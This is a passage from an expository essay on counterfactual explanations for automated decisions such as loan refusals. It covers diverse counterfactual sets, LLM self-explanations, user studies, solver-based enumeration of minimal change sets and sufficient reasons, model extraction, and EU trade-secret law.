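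Removing dominated candidates is the least controversial step, because it needs no view on how much each criterion matters. It removed about 83% of the candidates that reached it. But reducing the remaining 13 to one again requires comparing unlike criteria. The ideal-point method treats the criteria as equally important, and its rescaling depends on which candidates are present. If the example also included a candidate E, with a distance of 1 and an implausibility of 41, the method would select A instead of B. E is a poor compromise and would not win, but it would stretch the implausibility scale so much that the gap between A and B on that criterion almost vanishes.

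Two years later, Stefanowski writes that there is still no single best method for generating counterfactuals and no unified framework for evaluating explanations. He also suggests that the user could look at the whole Pareto front if it is small enough.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A person can also ask a language model what would have changed its answer. Nobody has specified a distance or a search procedure here, so the selection rule is however the model arrives at its reply.

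*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* found the trade-off between validity and minimality mentioned earlier. It tested seven models on three small tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. The researchers asked each model about every possible case, up to 1,936 per task, so they knew exactly where its decision boundary was and could find the closest counterfactual themselves.

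When the researchers did not ask for a small change, the models often made a much larger one than necessary. OpenAI's o3, asked to change a house so that it would predict a price above $1.5 million, chose the largest house the task allowed in 46% of cases. That reveals almost nothing about which features kept the original house below that price. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks, the models found the closest counterfactual in 15% of cases, compared with 3% without that request.

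Measuring distance was not the main obstacle, at least for the better models. o3 correctly picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials of a separate test, but it found the closest counterfactual in at most 26% of cases on any task.

The difficulty can be easier to see in arithmetic. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues asked a model to solve a problem about the weight of a parcel, then to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25. The model changed one weight from 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, and the model answered 26. Most of the seven models they tested produced valid counterfactuals for under 10% of such problems.

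Larger models are better at producing counterfactuals for text. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models edit film reviews and short passages to change the models' own classifications. The smallest models succeeded in 4% to 51% of cases, depending on the task and model family, and the largest in 87% to 94%. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, but the researchers did not measure whether a smaller edit would have worked. When a model was first asked to name the words behind its decision, its edits tended to be smaller and to match human judgements better, but they were not consistently more likely to change the decision.

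All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may understate what the best current ones can do. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found that training models on the measured effects of edits to their prompts made them substantially better at predicting whether an edit would change their behaviour, including on kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. But after training on the same data, each of two small models predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. The researchers found no evidence that a model has special access to the reasons for its own behaviour.

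Karvonen and colleagues also ran edited prompts through a model that misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. They try 5 to 15 edits in each investigation, which is enough to show that a particular change works but not that it is the smallest one that works.

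## What does a diverse set of counterfactuals add?

Barocas and colleagues' applicant could get his loan with a higher income or with more time in his job. The lender can't know from its records which would be easier for him, but it can describe both and let him choose. The main argument for giving several counterfactuals is that the recipient knows his own circumstances, so the provider only has to offer options that differ.

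*Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations* (Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues, 2023) compares 33 methods that return several counterfactuals and adds a second argument for diversity. A method that returns only one has to combine criteria such as proximity and plausibility into a single choice, and researchers rarely justify how they do this. Laugel and colleagues explained one prediction from each of two classifiers, combining the same two criteria in several ways, such as adding them up or taking the closest counterfactual among typical cases. The results were in quite different parts of the data. If there is no good reason to prefer one combination, the recipient may as well see counterfactuals with different strengths.

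They also cite research on teaching, in which medical students who learned a complex concept from a single analogy were at high risk of misunderstanding it. Several carefully chosen analogies worked better. This is only indirect support for diverse counterfactuals, because the analogies all described one concept, whereas an applicant's counterfactuals describe different ways to change the decision.

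### What "diverse" can mean

A lender could meet a demand for two counterfactuals with incomes of £40,001 and £40,002, so methods also require the counterfactuals to differ. Laugel and colleagues distinguish three kinds of difference:

- **Feature values.** The counterfactuals are far apart in the space of inputs. An income of £45,000 and one of £90,000 would count as different, even if both counterfactuals change the same features.
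- **Actions.** The counterfactuals ask the person to do different things, usually by changing different features. One might involve income and savings, and another debt and age.
- **Criteria.** The counterfactuals make different trade-offs. One might be the closest and another the most plausible.

Of the 33 methods, 24 aim for different feature values, one of which also aims for different criteria. Only six aim for different actions. Laugel and colleagues think the field should favor different actions instead, because two counterfactuals that are merely far apart do not meet any need the recipient has expressed. They make an exception for developers who are debugging a model and want to see where its decision boundary lies.

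Choosing counterfactuals by different criteria can help if the recipient can see how they differ. An applicant can see that one counterfactual changes fewer features than another, but somebody has to tell her that one of them resembles more of the lender's past applicants.

### How DiCE chooses a set

The best-known method for generating sets is DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. It searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ at the same time, by minimising this sum:

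(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms resemble Wachter and colleagues' penalties for missing the desired decision y and for distance, here averaged over the set. The third term is new and rewards diversity. It has a minus sign because the method minimizes the total. After trying various weights, Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1.

DiCE also changes the first term. If a lender grants loans at any score above 0.5 and the target is 1, Wachter and colleagues' squared penalty keeps pushing the counterfactual's score toward 1 even after it passes 0.5. DiCE uses a penalty that falls to zero once the score reaches about 0.73, so it doesn't push the search toward an enormous income.

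K is a square table that records how similar the counterfactuals are to each other. The entry for counterfactuals i and j is

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

The table K has an entry for each pair of counterfactuals, which is 1 if the two are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart. The determinant, det(K), condenses the table into one number. It is 0 if any two of the counterfactuals are identical, and it approaches 1 as they all move away from each other.

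With two counterfactuals at a distance d, the table has 1s on the diagonal and 1/(1 + d) in the other two cells, so

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + d)²

For the refused applicant in the loan model, we can take d to be the number of features on which two counterfactuals differ. "Income and debt" and "income and age" both change income, so they differ only on debt and age and score 1 − 1/3² = 0.889. "Income and savings" and "debt and age" differ on all four features and score 1 − 1/5² = 0.96.

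The other four pairs also score 0.889. Since all four change sets alter two features, they are equally close to her actual application on this count. DiCE's sum would therefore favour "income and savings" with "debt and age", a pair that mentions every feature in the model. (DiCE actually averages the differences over the features instead of adding them up. The scores are then 0.56 and 0.75, and the same pair wins.)

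For real models, DiCE starts from k random points and adjusts them in up to 5,000 small steps. It then undoes small changes to numerical features where the new decision holds without them. This reduces the number of features changed, but it doesn't guarantee minimal change sets, partly because DiCE doesn't undo changes to categorical features such as occupation.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets. Nearly all of its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they asked for ten. Without the diversity term, the search returned more duplicates and failures as the number requested grew.

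One DiCE example shows that a diverse set can help someone contest a decision as well as change it. A model trained on the COMPAS data predicted that a woman with ten earlier offences would reoffend. DiCE returned four counterfactuals, and one of them changed only her race, from African-American to Caucasian. She can't act on that counterfactual, but it would give her strong grounds for complaint. A method that returned a single counterfactual about her record would not have revealed this.

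### Other ways to build a set

A method can also enforce differences with constraints. Chris Russell's 2019 method for linear models, which add up weighted features much as the loan model does, finds one counterfactual, excludes it and searches again. In the loan example, a lender could find "income and savings", forbid that combination and find another. After four rounds, the lender would have all the minimal change sets and could stop. DiCE has no such stopping point, because it returns as many counterfactuals as the provider requests, if it can find them.

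In 2020, Susanne Dandl, Christoph Molnar and others proposed returning the whole Pareto front instead. In the earlier example with candidates A, B and C, Stępka and colleagues' procedure picked B as the best compromise, whereas this approach would keep all three. No one has to decide in advance how to weigh distance against implausibility, but the recipient then has to do so, and the front may be long.

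A third approach draws counterfactuals at random, with better ones more likely to be drawn. Furman, Marszałek and colleagues (2026) do this in *CounterFlowNet*. Their model picks a feature, gives it a new value, and then either picks another feature or stops. They train it so that the probability of producing a given counterfactual is proportional to its reward, the product of separate scores for validity, proximity, plausibility and sparsity. An invalid counterfactual scores zero for validity, so its reward is zero.

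In the loan model, suppose that every change adds 1 to the distance, all combinations are equally plausible, and the four scores have equal weight. A valid counterfactual with m changes then has a reward of e⁻ᵐ for proximity times e⁻⁽ᵐ⁻¹⁾ for sparsity. Each of the four minimal change sets would come up in about 22% of draws. The remaining 12% or so would be larger sets with an unnecessary change.

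This kind of sampling gives every good counterfactual a chance of being drawn, without a separate measure of diversity. But CounterFlowNet draws many candidates and keeps the distinct ones with the highest rewards, so slight variants of one counterfactual could fill the list if they all have high rewards.

### What diversity costs

Moving counterfactuals away from each other tends to move them away from the person's actual situation too. Mothilal and colleagues found that DiCE's counterfactuals were less close than those from the same search without the diversity term. Furman and colleagues report more recent figures. On a census dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, three methods gave these results:

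| Method | Distance (numerical features) | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| DiCE, searching existing data | 0.44 | 0.06 |
| CounterFlowNet | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| DiCoFlex | 0.85 | 0.40 |

DiCoFlex, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, produced the most diverse sets and the most distant counterfactuals on all five datasets in this comparison. Its sets for the census data were nearly twice as diverse as CounterFlowNet's, but the counterfactuals were more than four times as far away. Recipients would have more varied options but would have to change more to follow them.

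CounterFlowNet beat this version of DiCE on both proximity and diversity, so how much proximity is lost for diversity depends on the method. A method that searches badly can be worse on both. Within CounterFlowNet, however, giving more weight to proximity made the sets less diverse, so a provider using a good method still has to decide how much proximity to give up for diversity.

Some diversity comes from unrealistic cases. Asael, Deutch and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints*, checked DiCE's output against rules about combinations that do not occur in the data, such as a Manhattan flat with ten bedrooms. Depending on the dataset, between 55.9% and 100% of its counterfactuals broke at least one rule. They then moved each unrealistic counterfactual to a nearby realistic point, and searched again if it no longer changed the decision. On most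 datasets, this worsened proximity by less than 10% and diversity by about 3%. Providers therefore have little excuse for showing impossible cases for the sake of variety, although searching for realistic ones can take much longer.

### The set is still a selection

A provider that offers a set still has to choose its size, the measure of diversity and the weight that diversity gets. DiCE's determinant can compare sets of the same size, but it can't be used to choose the size, because with distances like those in the loan model, adding a counterfactual never raises it. The best score in that model is 0.96 for two change sets, 0.78 for three and 0.62 for all four. Two different sets of three tie at 0.78, so the provider again needs a way to break ties.

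The determinant can also give near-duplicates a high score. In an example from Asael and colleagues, two flats in Queens that differ by one bedroom and 100 square feet score 0.786 out of a maximum of 1. A flat in Manhattan and a house in Brooklyn that differ on every feature score 0.983. If a model has only one short route across its decision boundary, a request for five counterfactuals could easily produce five versions of that route.

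In one of Mothilal and colleagues' examples, a model trained on data from the company LendingClub predicted that a borrower would default. DiCE's four counterfactuals have incomes from about $61,000 to $131,000 and also vary in features such as state of residence and loan purpose. But all four raise the loan grade from D to A or B. LendingClub assigns that grade itself, so the borrower can't pursue any of the four options unless the lender gives them a better grade.

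Mothilal and colleagues suggest letting users say which features can't change, and excluding the grade would have prevented this. But the lender would then need to know something about the borrower's options, although the argument for diverse sets was that the lender wouldn't need that knowledge.

A set of counterfactuals can also be diverse without being representative. In the loan model, income is in three of the four minimal change sets and savings are in only one. The most diverse pair includes each feature once, which might suggest that savings matter as much as income. A measure that rewards difference tends to favour the unusual option, which here is the only one that involves savings.

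The applicant also can't work out the missing options from those she sees. Suppose she learns that changing income and savings would have worked, and that changing debt and age would have too. She might try combining one change from each pair. Income with either debt or age would get her the loan, but savings with either debt or age would not. She can't tell which combinations work from the explanation she was given, though she could from a complete list if it were short enough to read.

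Laugel and colleagues point out that many methods let the user choose the number of counterfactuals with no warning that larger sets become redundant. DiCE starts from random points, so the same request can produce a different set on another run.

### Do people do better with several?

Mothilal and colleagues tested counterfactuals on a simple program instead of people, leaving human studies to later research. They gave the program the original case and its counterfactuals, and it predicted the model's decision on each new case by copying the decision for the nearest case it had been given. Diverse sets mostly helped the program about as much as sets made without the diversity term. Its predictions improved quickly as the number of counterfactuals grew, and the researchers suggest that two may be enough to give a reasonable picture of the model's decisions on similar cases. The test therefore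 gives some support for showing more than one counterfactual, but little for making them diverse.

For her doctoral thesis, *Conception et évaluation d’interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, Bove (2023) recruited 112 volunteers in Paris with little knowledge of AI or finance, and analysed results from 109. They read about Swann, a freelance graphic designer whose loan application had failed, and saw one of three screens. The first showed one counterfactual, the second showed 23 from DiCE, and the third showed the same 23 with filters and labels for how hard each change would be.

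| Screen | Correct answers out of 7 | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual | 4.16 | 2.1 |
| 23 counterfactuals | 5.14 | 2.5 |
| 23 with comparison aids | 5.00 | 2.9 |

Both groups that saw 23 counterfactuals understood significantly more than the group that saw one. The seven questions were about a counterfactual that all three groups saw, so the group that saw only one didn't do worse merely because it was asked about something it hadn't seen. Seeing other examples apparently helped people understand what a counterfactual is.

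The result for satisfaction is weaker. The published version, *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, reports in its abstract that several examples also improved satisfaction. But according to the thesis, the improvement over one counterfactual was significant only with the comparison aids. Most participants were dissatisfied whichever screen they saw. Bove thinks this may be partly because DiCE suited her model poorly and produced some surprising suggestions, such as a huge change in the size of the loan.

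Participants' written answers show both a benefit and a danger of seeing many counterfactuals. Of the 35 people who saw one counterfactual, 21 added reasons of their own for the refusal, such as the lack of a savings account. Fewer did so with 23 counterfactuals (15 without the aids and 11 with them). But 15 people in those two groups thought they could combine changes from different counterfactuals, and, as in the loan model, such combinations are not guaranteed to work. One said the best way to get the loan was to borrow less, find a new job and wait ten years, which were changes from three separate counterfactuals.

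*Using LLMs for Explaining Sets of Counterfactual Examples to Final Users* (2024) addresses this kind of difficulty by using a language model to explain the set to the recipient. According to the paper, a DiCE set can offer useful paths "provided they are understood properly".

Bove's study compared one counterfactual with 23, which gives little evidence on whether three would do as well. It also had no group that saw 23 similar counterfactuals, so it can't show that diversity was what helped. The questions tested whether people understood the explanation, not whether they could use it to get a different decision.

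### Are counterfactuals the right format for getting a different decision?

Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested that in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. Participants acted as career advisers to students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had a rating from 0 to 5 stars in four skills, and a course in a skill added one star. Advisers could choose up to four courses over three semesters. They earned a bonus if the student's new application succeeded. The students were struggling to pay their rent, so the bonus was larger if the student could reapply sooner.

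The course timetable stood for everything about a person's life that a model doesn't know. Depending on the timetable, the courses in the counterfactual took two or three semesters, and when they took three, a different successful combination took only two. The researchers compared counterfactuals with reason codes, which here were a ranked list of the three most important skills.

In the first experiment, 100 participants saw one counterfactual for some students and reason codes for others. Success rates were almost the same, at 78.5% with a counterfactual and 77.2% with reason codes. When the timetable suited the counterfactual, successful plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with the counterfactual and 2.08 with reason codes. When the timetable didn't suit it, they took an average of 2.90 and 2.47 semesters, respectively. In those cases, most participants followed the counterfactual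 closely even though it was slow.

In a later experiment, 102 participants saw either two counterfactuals or reason codes for each student. The success rate was 88.1% with two counterfactuals and 72.3% with reason codes. The speed of successful plans depended on whether the timetable suited either option:

| Options that took two semesters | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2.00 semesters | 2.01 semesters |
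| One | 2.13 semesters | 2.34 semesters |
| Neither | 2.95 semesters | 2.36 semesters |

The middle row is the best evidence for this section's opening argument. The researchers' model had no information about the timetable, but when one of the two options suited it, advisers usually found that option and used it. The last row shows the argument's limit. When neither option suited the timetable, advisers tended to follow one of them anyway. Some wrote that they had no choice, although there was a faster route that the explanation did not include.

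The rise from 78.5% to 88.1% is only suggestive, because no participant chose between one counterfactual and two. The experiments had different participants, and the second included timetables that the first did not. The researchers also picked the second counterfactual to fit their timetables, so the study did not test a diversity measure such as DiCE's.

Reason codes may have done well partly because the simulated employer used a linear model, in which a star in a given skill always adds the same amount. A ranking of skills helps people understand such a model, but it would help less where features interact, as they do in Fernández-Loría and colleagues' two small models.

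Despite the slower plans, about three-quarters of participants in both experiments preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, often because the counterfactuals were specific. Those who preferred reason codes said that a ranking left them freer to adapt their plans, and one pointed out that a counterfactual shows only one example of a successful application when there may be others. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend that researchers look beyond counterfactuals for recourse, and that those who use them offer more than one. They used only two themselves because an employer or lender that discloses enough counterfactuals may reveal its decision rule.

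## Could the explanation be all the minimal counterfactuals?

When Upadhyay and colleagues showed two counterfactuals, advisers tended to follow one of them even if a faster route existed. A provider that disclosed every minimal counterfactual would leave out no combination of features and would not need a distance measure, a diversity score or a way to break ties. The refused loan applicant would learn that changing any of four pairs of features would have been enough: income and debt, income and age, income and savings, or debt and age.

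### Finding every minimal change set

Some researchers compute such lists with solvers. They translate the model into logical or arithmetic constraints, and the solver either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that none exist. They can then check whether any input that keeps certain features at their actual values gets a different decision.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, find one minimal change set by going through the features once. All the features are free to change at first. The procedure then tries to fix each one at its actual value, and keeps it fixed if the solver can still reach a different decision. In the loan model, it could go like this:

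1. Fix income. The other three features can bring 5 points, so income stays fixed.
2. Fix debt as well. Age and savings can bring only 3 points, so debt has to stay free.
3. Fix age. Debt and savings can bring only 3 points, so age has to stay free.
4. Fix savings. Debt and age can bring 4 points, so savings stay fixed.

The procedure returns debt and age. If it took the features in the opposite order, it would return income and debt, so a provider that stops here is still using a selection rule. To find the other sets, the program forbids any change that contains a set it has already found, then searches again. It stops when the solver proves that no successful change remains.

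### Sufficient reasons

The applicant might also ask which of her present circumstances made the refusal certain. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) introduced the term "sufficient reason" for a smallest group of features whose present values guarantee the decision, whatever the others are. "Smallest" means that no feature in the group is superfluous. The loan refusal has three sufficient reasons:

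| Features that keep their present values | Most points the others can bring | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Income and debt | 2 + 1 = 3 | Refused |
| Income and age | 2 + 1 = 3 | Refused |
| Debt, age and savings | 3 | Refused |

No smaller group of fixed features is enough, because the others can still add at least 4 points. They can add 5 if only income is fixed, and 6 if only debt or only age is fixed. If debt and age are both fixed, income and savings can add exactly 4. If savings and either debt or age are fixed, the remaining features can add 5.

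We can also get these three groups from the four minimal change sets without adding up any points. Each sufficient reason overlaps every minimal change set, and no smaller part of it does. Income is in three of the change sets, so a group that includes income needs only debt or age to overlap the fourth. A group without income needs debt, age and savings, because each forms a change set with income.

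This works because a group of features guarantees the refusal exactly when every successful change alters at least one of them. Every successful change contains a minimal one, so checking the minimal change sets is enough. Conversely, a successful change must alter at least one feature in every sufficient reason, since otherwise the refusal would still be guaranteed. Changing income and savings succeeds because income is in two of the sufficient reasons and savings are in the third.

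Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved the relationship in general. They built on a 1987 theorem by Raymond Reiter about diagnosing faults in a system. A group that overlaps every set in a collection is a "hitting set", so the result goes by the name of hitting-set duality. (Papers in this area usually call sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and minimal change sets "contrastive explanations".)

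It follows that a feature is in some sufficient reason exactly when it is in some minimal change set, a result that *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states as a proposition. It also follows that if changing one feature alone could have reversed the decision, that feature is in every sufficient reason.

That can expose discrimination. In an example that Darwiche and Ji discuss, an academic programme admits Luna. She has applied before, and her record shows a rich hometown, work experience, good grades and a pass in the entrance exam. The decision has four sufficient reasons:

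- exam, grades and hometown
- exam, work experience and hometown
- exam, earlier application and hometown
- grades, work experience and hometown

Someone who saw only one of these might think Luna's hometown was just one advantage among several. The full list shows that other facts can replace her exam result or grades, but nothing can replace her hometown. If she came from somewhere poorer and nothing else changed, the programme would reject her.

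Even a full list of minimal counterfactuals is complete for only one question. Ignatiev and colleagues' 2020 theorem applies when any different decision counts as a change. Suppose a lender can refuse a loan, offer it at a high interest rate or offer it at a low one. The sufficient reasons for a refusal then correspond to the ways of getting a loan at either rate. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who would accept only a low rate, so she would need a different list.

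### How short can a complete explanation be?

A complete explanation can cover all four minimal change sets in one sentence instead of listing them. The lender could tell the applicant that she would have got the loan if she had met the income condition and any one of the others, or both the debt and age conditions.

If the lender requires any 10 of 20 equal conditions, an applicant who meets none has 184,756 minimal change sets, but "meet any ten of the twenty" describes them all. The number of minimal counterfactuals is therefore a poor guide to how long a complete explanation must be.

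Darwiche and Ji work with a formula called the complete reason. For the loan refusal it is:

(income or debt) and (income or age) and (income or savings) and (debt or age)

Here "income" means "income is at its present level", and likewise for the other features. Each bracket is a minimal change set, because the refusal holds only while at least one feature in each bracket stays as it is. Multiplying out the brackets and dropping redundant terms gives the three sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji derive the formula directly from a decision tree, without first listing the minimal change sets or the sufficient reasons. The formula can be compact even if the number of sufficient reasons is exponential.

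Some lists, however, have no short form. With 20 features, any collection of ten-feature sets could be the minimal change sets of some model, which makes 2^184,756 possible lists. There are far fewer short texts than lists, so in any notation most of these lists would take about 23,000 characters or more. Trained models are probably more regular than that, but Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) point out that finding the shortest formula is a very hard problem, and that compressing a finished list does not reduce the work of computing it.

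### What the full list omits

The four minimal change sets do not determine how many points each condition carries. All three of these schemes produce them:

| Income | Debt | Age | Savings | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |

Income is worth three times as much as savings in the lender's actual scheme and ten times as much in the last scheme. The applicant learns how the decision depends on her circumstances, but not the model's weights or by how much each combination would pass.

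The list also describes the model only as it applies to her current situation. Another applicant, who meets only the age condition, has 2 points. She could get the loan by changing income alone or debt alone, so her list has two entries, and neither mentions age. But if she turns 60 while paying off her debt, the lender will still refuse her. Barocas and colleagues warn about this kind of omission. An applicant told only to earn more and owe less might change jobs, not knowing that the model also rewards staying in one job for a long time.

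Ignatiev and colleagues' 2026 paper deals with this by stating which features have to stay the same. The younger applicant's explanation would be that she can get the loan by bringing her debt below £5,000 while she is under 60, whatever happens to her income and savings. Such an explanation describes a region of successful inputs instead of one point.

How many features such a statement leaves free to vary depends on the model. In tests on boosted trees, which add up the scores of many small decision trees, and on small neural networks, the median explanation changed one feature. With boosted trees, a median of 7 other features had to stay the same, and on average 58% of all features could take any value. With neural networks, a median of 17 had to stay the same, and only 17% could take any value. An instruction to change one feature and keep 17 others fixed gives a stronger guarantee than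 an ordinary counterfactual, but it is hard to follow, and a complete explanation would need a statement like this for every minimal change set.

Ranges such as "above £40,000" help with numerical features too. *Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces single values with ranges and shows that the hitting-set duality still holds. In tree-based models, the ranges come from the model's thresholds, which neural networks generally lack. There are still finitely many sets of features to change, but the combinations of new values may have no short description.

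### What solvers can handle

In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues listed every minimal change set and every sufficient reason for each case in six datasets. The models were boosted trees, with 50 trees per class. The averages per decision were:

| Dataset | Minimal change sets | Sufficient reasons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 4.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
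| Spambase | 10.6 | 8.1 | 2.9 |
| Adult | 11.9 | 9.4 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 21.1 | 16.4 | 1.0 |
| German | 66.8 | 59.2 | 16.9 |

Computing all the minimal counterfactuals is practical for models of this size, and for some of them the whole list would fit in a short letter. The COMPAS average is well below the median of 13 that Audemard and colleagues found with decision trees, but the models differ and the decision-tree counts were probably too high.

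The lists get much longer if they include the new values. The 2026 paper tried to find all the counterfactuals that change the fewest features, together with every combination of value ranges that works. It used boosted trees again, with 3,755 decisions from 21 datasets and a limit of five minutes per decision on a laptop. The search ran out of time for 428 decisions, about 11%. The finished lists had a median of 19 entries, but the longest had 17,697. Finding a single minimal change set took less than a second on average and never reached the limit.

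The worst-case difficulty depends on the type of model and on which kind of set the provider wants. A decision tree's minimal change sets are easy to list, but *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (2023) notes that there can be exponentially many sufficient reasons. The duality helps explain how one list can be short when the other is long. If a decision has ten minimal change sets of two features each, and no two sets share a feature, a sufficient reason must take one feature from each set, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sufficient reasons.

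Finding just the smallest set of changes can also be hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) cites proofs that this is easy for decision trees but NP-hard for neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard for decision trees and harder still for neural networks.

Models that add up separate contributions are an exception. In the loan model, we can find a smallest sufficient reason by fixing the features with the most points until the rest can't reach 4. Fixing income and debt leaves at most 3 points, so we can stop. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that such shortcuts fail in general once features interact, even if each interaction involves only a small, fixed number of them. The problem then becomes as hard as it is for neural networks of any kind, although the paper gives efficient methods for models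 with few overlapping interactions.

The neural networks in the 2026 experiments had between 273 and 1,121 parameters. The largest was about the size of the network Wachter and colleagues used to predict law students' grades. Finding one minimal change set with its guaranteed region took 0.3 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most, but the researchers did not try to list every counterfactual for these networks. Exact methods therefore suit the tabular models that a lender might use, but these results give no reason to expect complete lists for networks with billions of parameters.

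People can also have trouble using a long list. The median list of 19 is close in length to the 23 counterfactuals that Bove showed her participants. Some participants combined changes from different examples in ways that might not work. A complete rule such as "income and any one of the others, or debt and age" might prevent that mistake, since it shows which combinations succeed. Bove's participants saw only separate examples, so we can't tell from her study how well people would understand such a rule.

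### Disclosure and trade secrets

A provider may refuse to disclose a complete explanation even if it is short and easy to compute. Barocas and colleagues say that businesses like counterfactual explanations partly because these let them give reasons without revealing the whole model. Offering more varied counterfactuals, or a tool for trying out changes, would help applicants find an option that suits them but would eventually reveal enough to reconstruct the model. Barocas and colleagues think firms that worry about competitors, or about applicants gaming the system, are unlikely to allow much of this.

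In the loan example, a competitor who saw the first complete explanation and the thresholds could copy every decision, but could not work out the points. Meeting another condition never lowers an applicant's score, so applicants get the loan if, and only if, they meet all the conditions in at least one of the four minimal change sets. The list for the applicant who meets only the age condition would reveal less, because it determines the decisions only for people under 60. Explaining a clear refusal can thus reveal more about the lender's decisions than explaining a near miss.

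Studies of other models suggest that the concern is realistic. In *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) prove that one closest counterfactual can be enough to recover a linear model's entire decision boundary under ordinary straight-line distance. With other distances, including the sum of absolute changes that Wachter and colleagues prefer, the number needed can grow with the number of features. In *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025) reproduced all the decisions of decision trees and random forests from enough closest counterfactuals.

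A provider can't avoid the risk of its model being copied just by showing counterfactuals that are not the closest. The method in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) only needs counterfactuals reasonably near the decision boundary. Khouna and colleagues also tested two older methods that train an imitation of the model, and found that DiCE's counterfactuals produced better imitations than the closest ones did. They think this is because DiCE's are more diverse, so the variety that is useful to applicants may also make the model easier to copy.

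Most of these methods require many explanations for inputs that the copier chooses, whereas an ordinary applicant gets an explanation of one decision about herself. A lender could therefore protect a complex model by limiting the number of requests, without shortening each explanation, although applicants could still pool what they receive. For a linear model, Otto and colleagues' result also weakens the case for secrecy, because if a single closest counterfactual can reveal the boundary, withholding the others may protect very little.

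European law does not leave the matter to the provider. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that made the assessment argued that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the company should disclose, among other things, its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. In the loan example, that would be the table of points, which contains more information than all four minimal counterfactuals together.

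The Court of Justice of the European Union said that merely communicating an algorithm is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. It also ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the information to the competent authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A regulator could therefore examine the complete set of counterfactuals while the applicant received only some, though that does not settle whether she is owed the rest.

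## Do the counterfactuals contradict one another, and can a true one mislead?

In their chapter of the textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Dandl and Molnar make the well-known criticism that the counterfactuals for a single decision contradict each other. They compare the counterfactuals to the witnesses in *Rashomon*, because each explains the outcome differently. One counterfactual might change feature A, while another leaves A as it is and changes feature B, which they call "a contradiction".

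In one worked example, a model gives a 58-year-old woman a 24.2% chance of being a good credit risk. She has an unskilled job and wants to borrow for 48 months. The example lists ten counterfactuals that raise the figure above 50%. In the first, she has a skilled job and borrows for 20 months less. In the seventh, the job is still unskilled, but the applicant is a man, is three years younger and borrows for 24 months less.

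Dandl and Molnar suggest either reporting all the counterfactuals or choosing the best one by some criterion. Hasan and Talbert (2022), in *Mitigating the Rashomon Effect in Counterfactual Explanation*, propose a shortlist instead. They repeat the point about contradictory stories, but they worry mainly that people with too many options will feel overwhelmed and choose badly. They used DiCE to generate up to ten counterfactuals for each of 400 LendingClub borrowers, then cut each list to at most four with a game between two computer players. One player draws a counterfactual at random. The other sees it, draws another and compares the two on how difficult and how large the changes are, how long they take and how willing the person is to make them. The second player's counterfactual goes on the shortlist if neither player would gain by switching, or if the first player's is not better by more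 than a set margin.

To test the shortlists, Hasan and Talbert picked the best counterfactual for each test case by hand and checked how closely the game's output matched it. The match was best when the game returned one counterfactual, weaker when it returned more, and worst with the full list. But when the game returned several, they took one at random, which would make matches rarer on longer lists even if the game did nothing useful. No borrowers took part in the test. The method may make choosing easier, but it does not address contradiction, because even four counterfactuals could contradict each other.

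### Two true sentences

Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. In the loan model, "with a higher income and more savings, you would have got the loan" and "with less debt and under the age of 60, you would have got the loan" are both true, because each pair of changes adds 4 points. They describe the model's output for two different inputs. They would contradict each other only if the model both granted and refused the loan for the same input, which a fixed model can't do.

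Valid counterfactuals for the same decision can all be true, unlike the accounts of the witnesses in *Rashomon*, who describe the same killing and cannot all be right. Dandl and Molnar call the problem one of "multiple truths", and reporting all the counterfactuals would do little to solve it if some of them were false.

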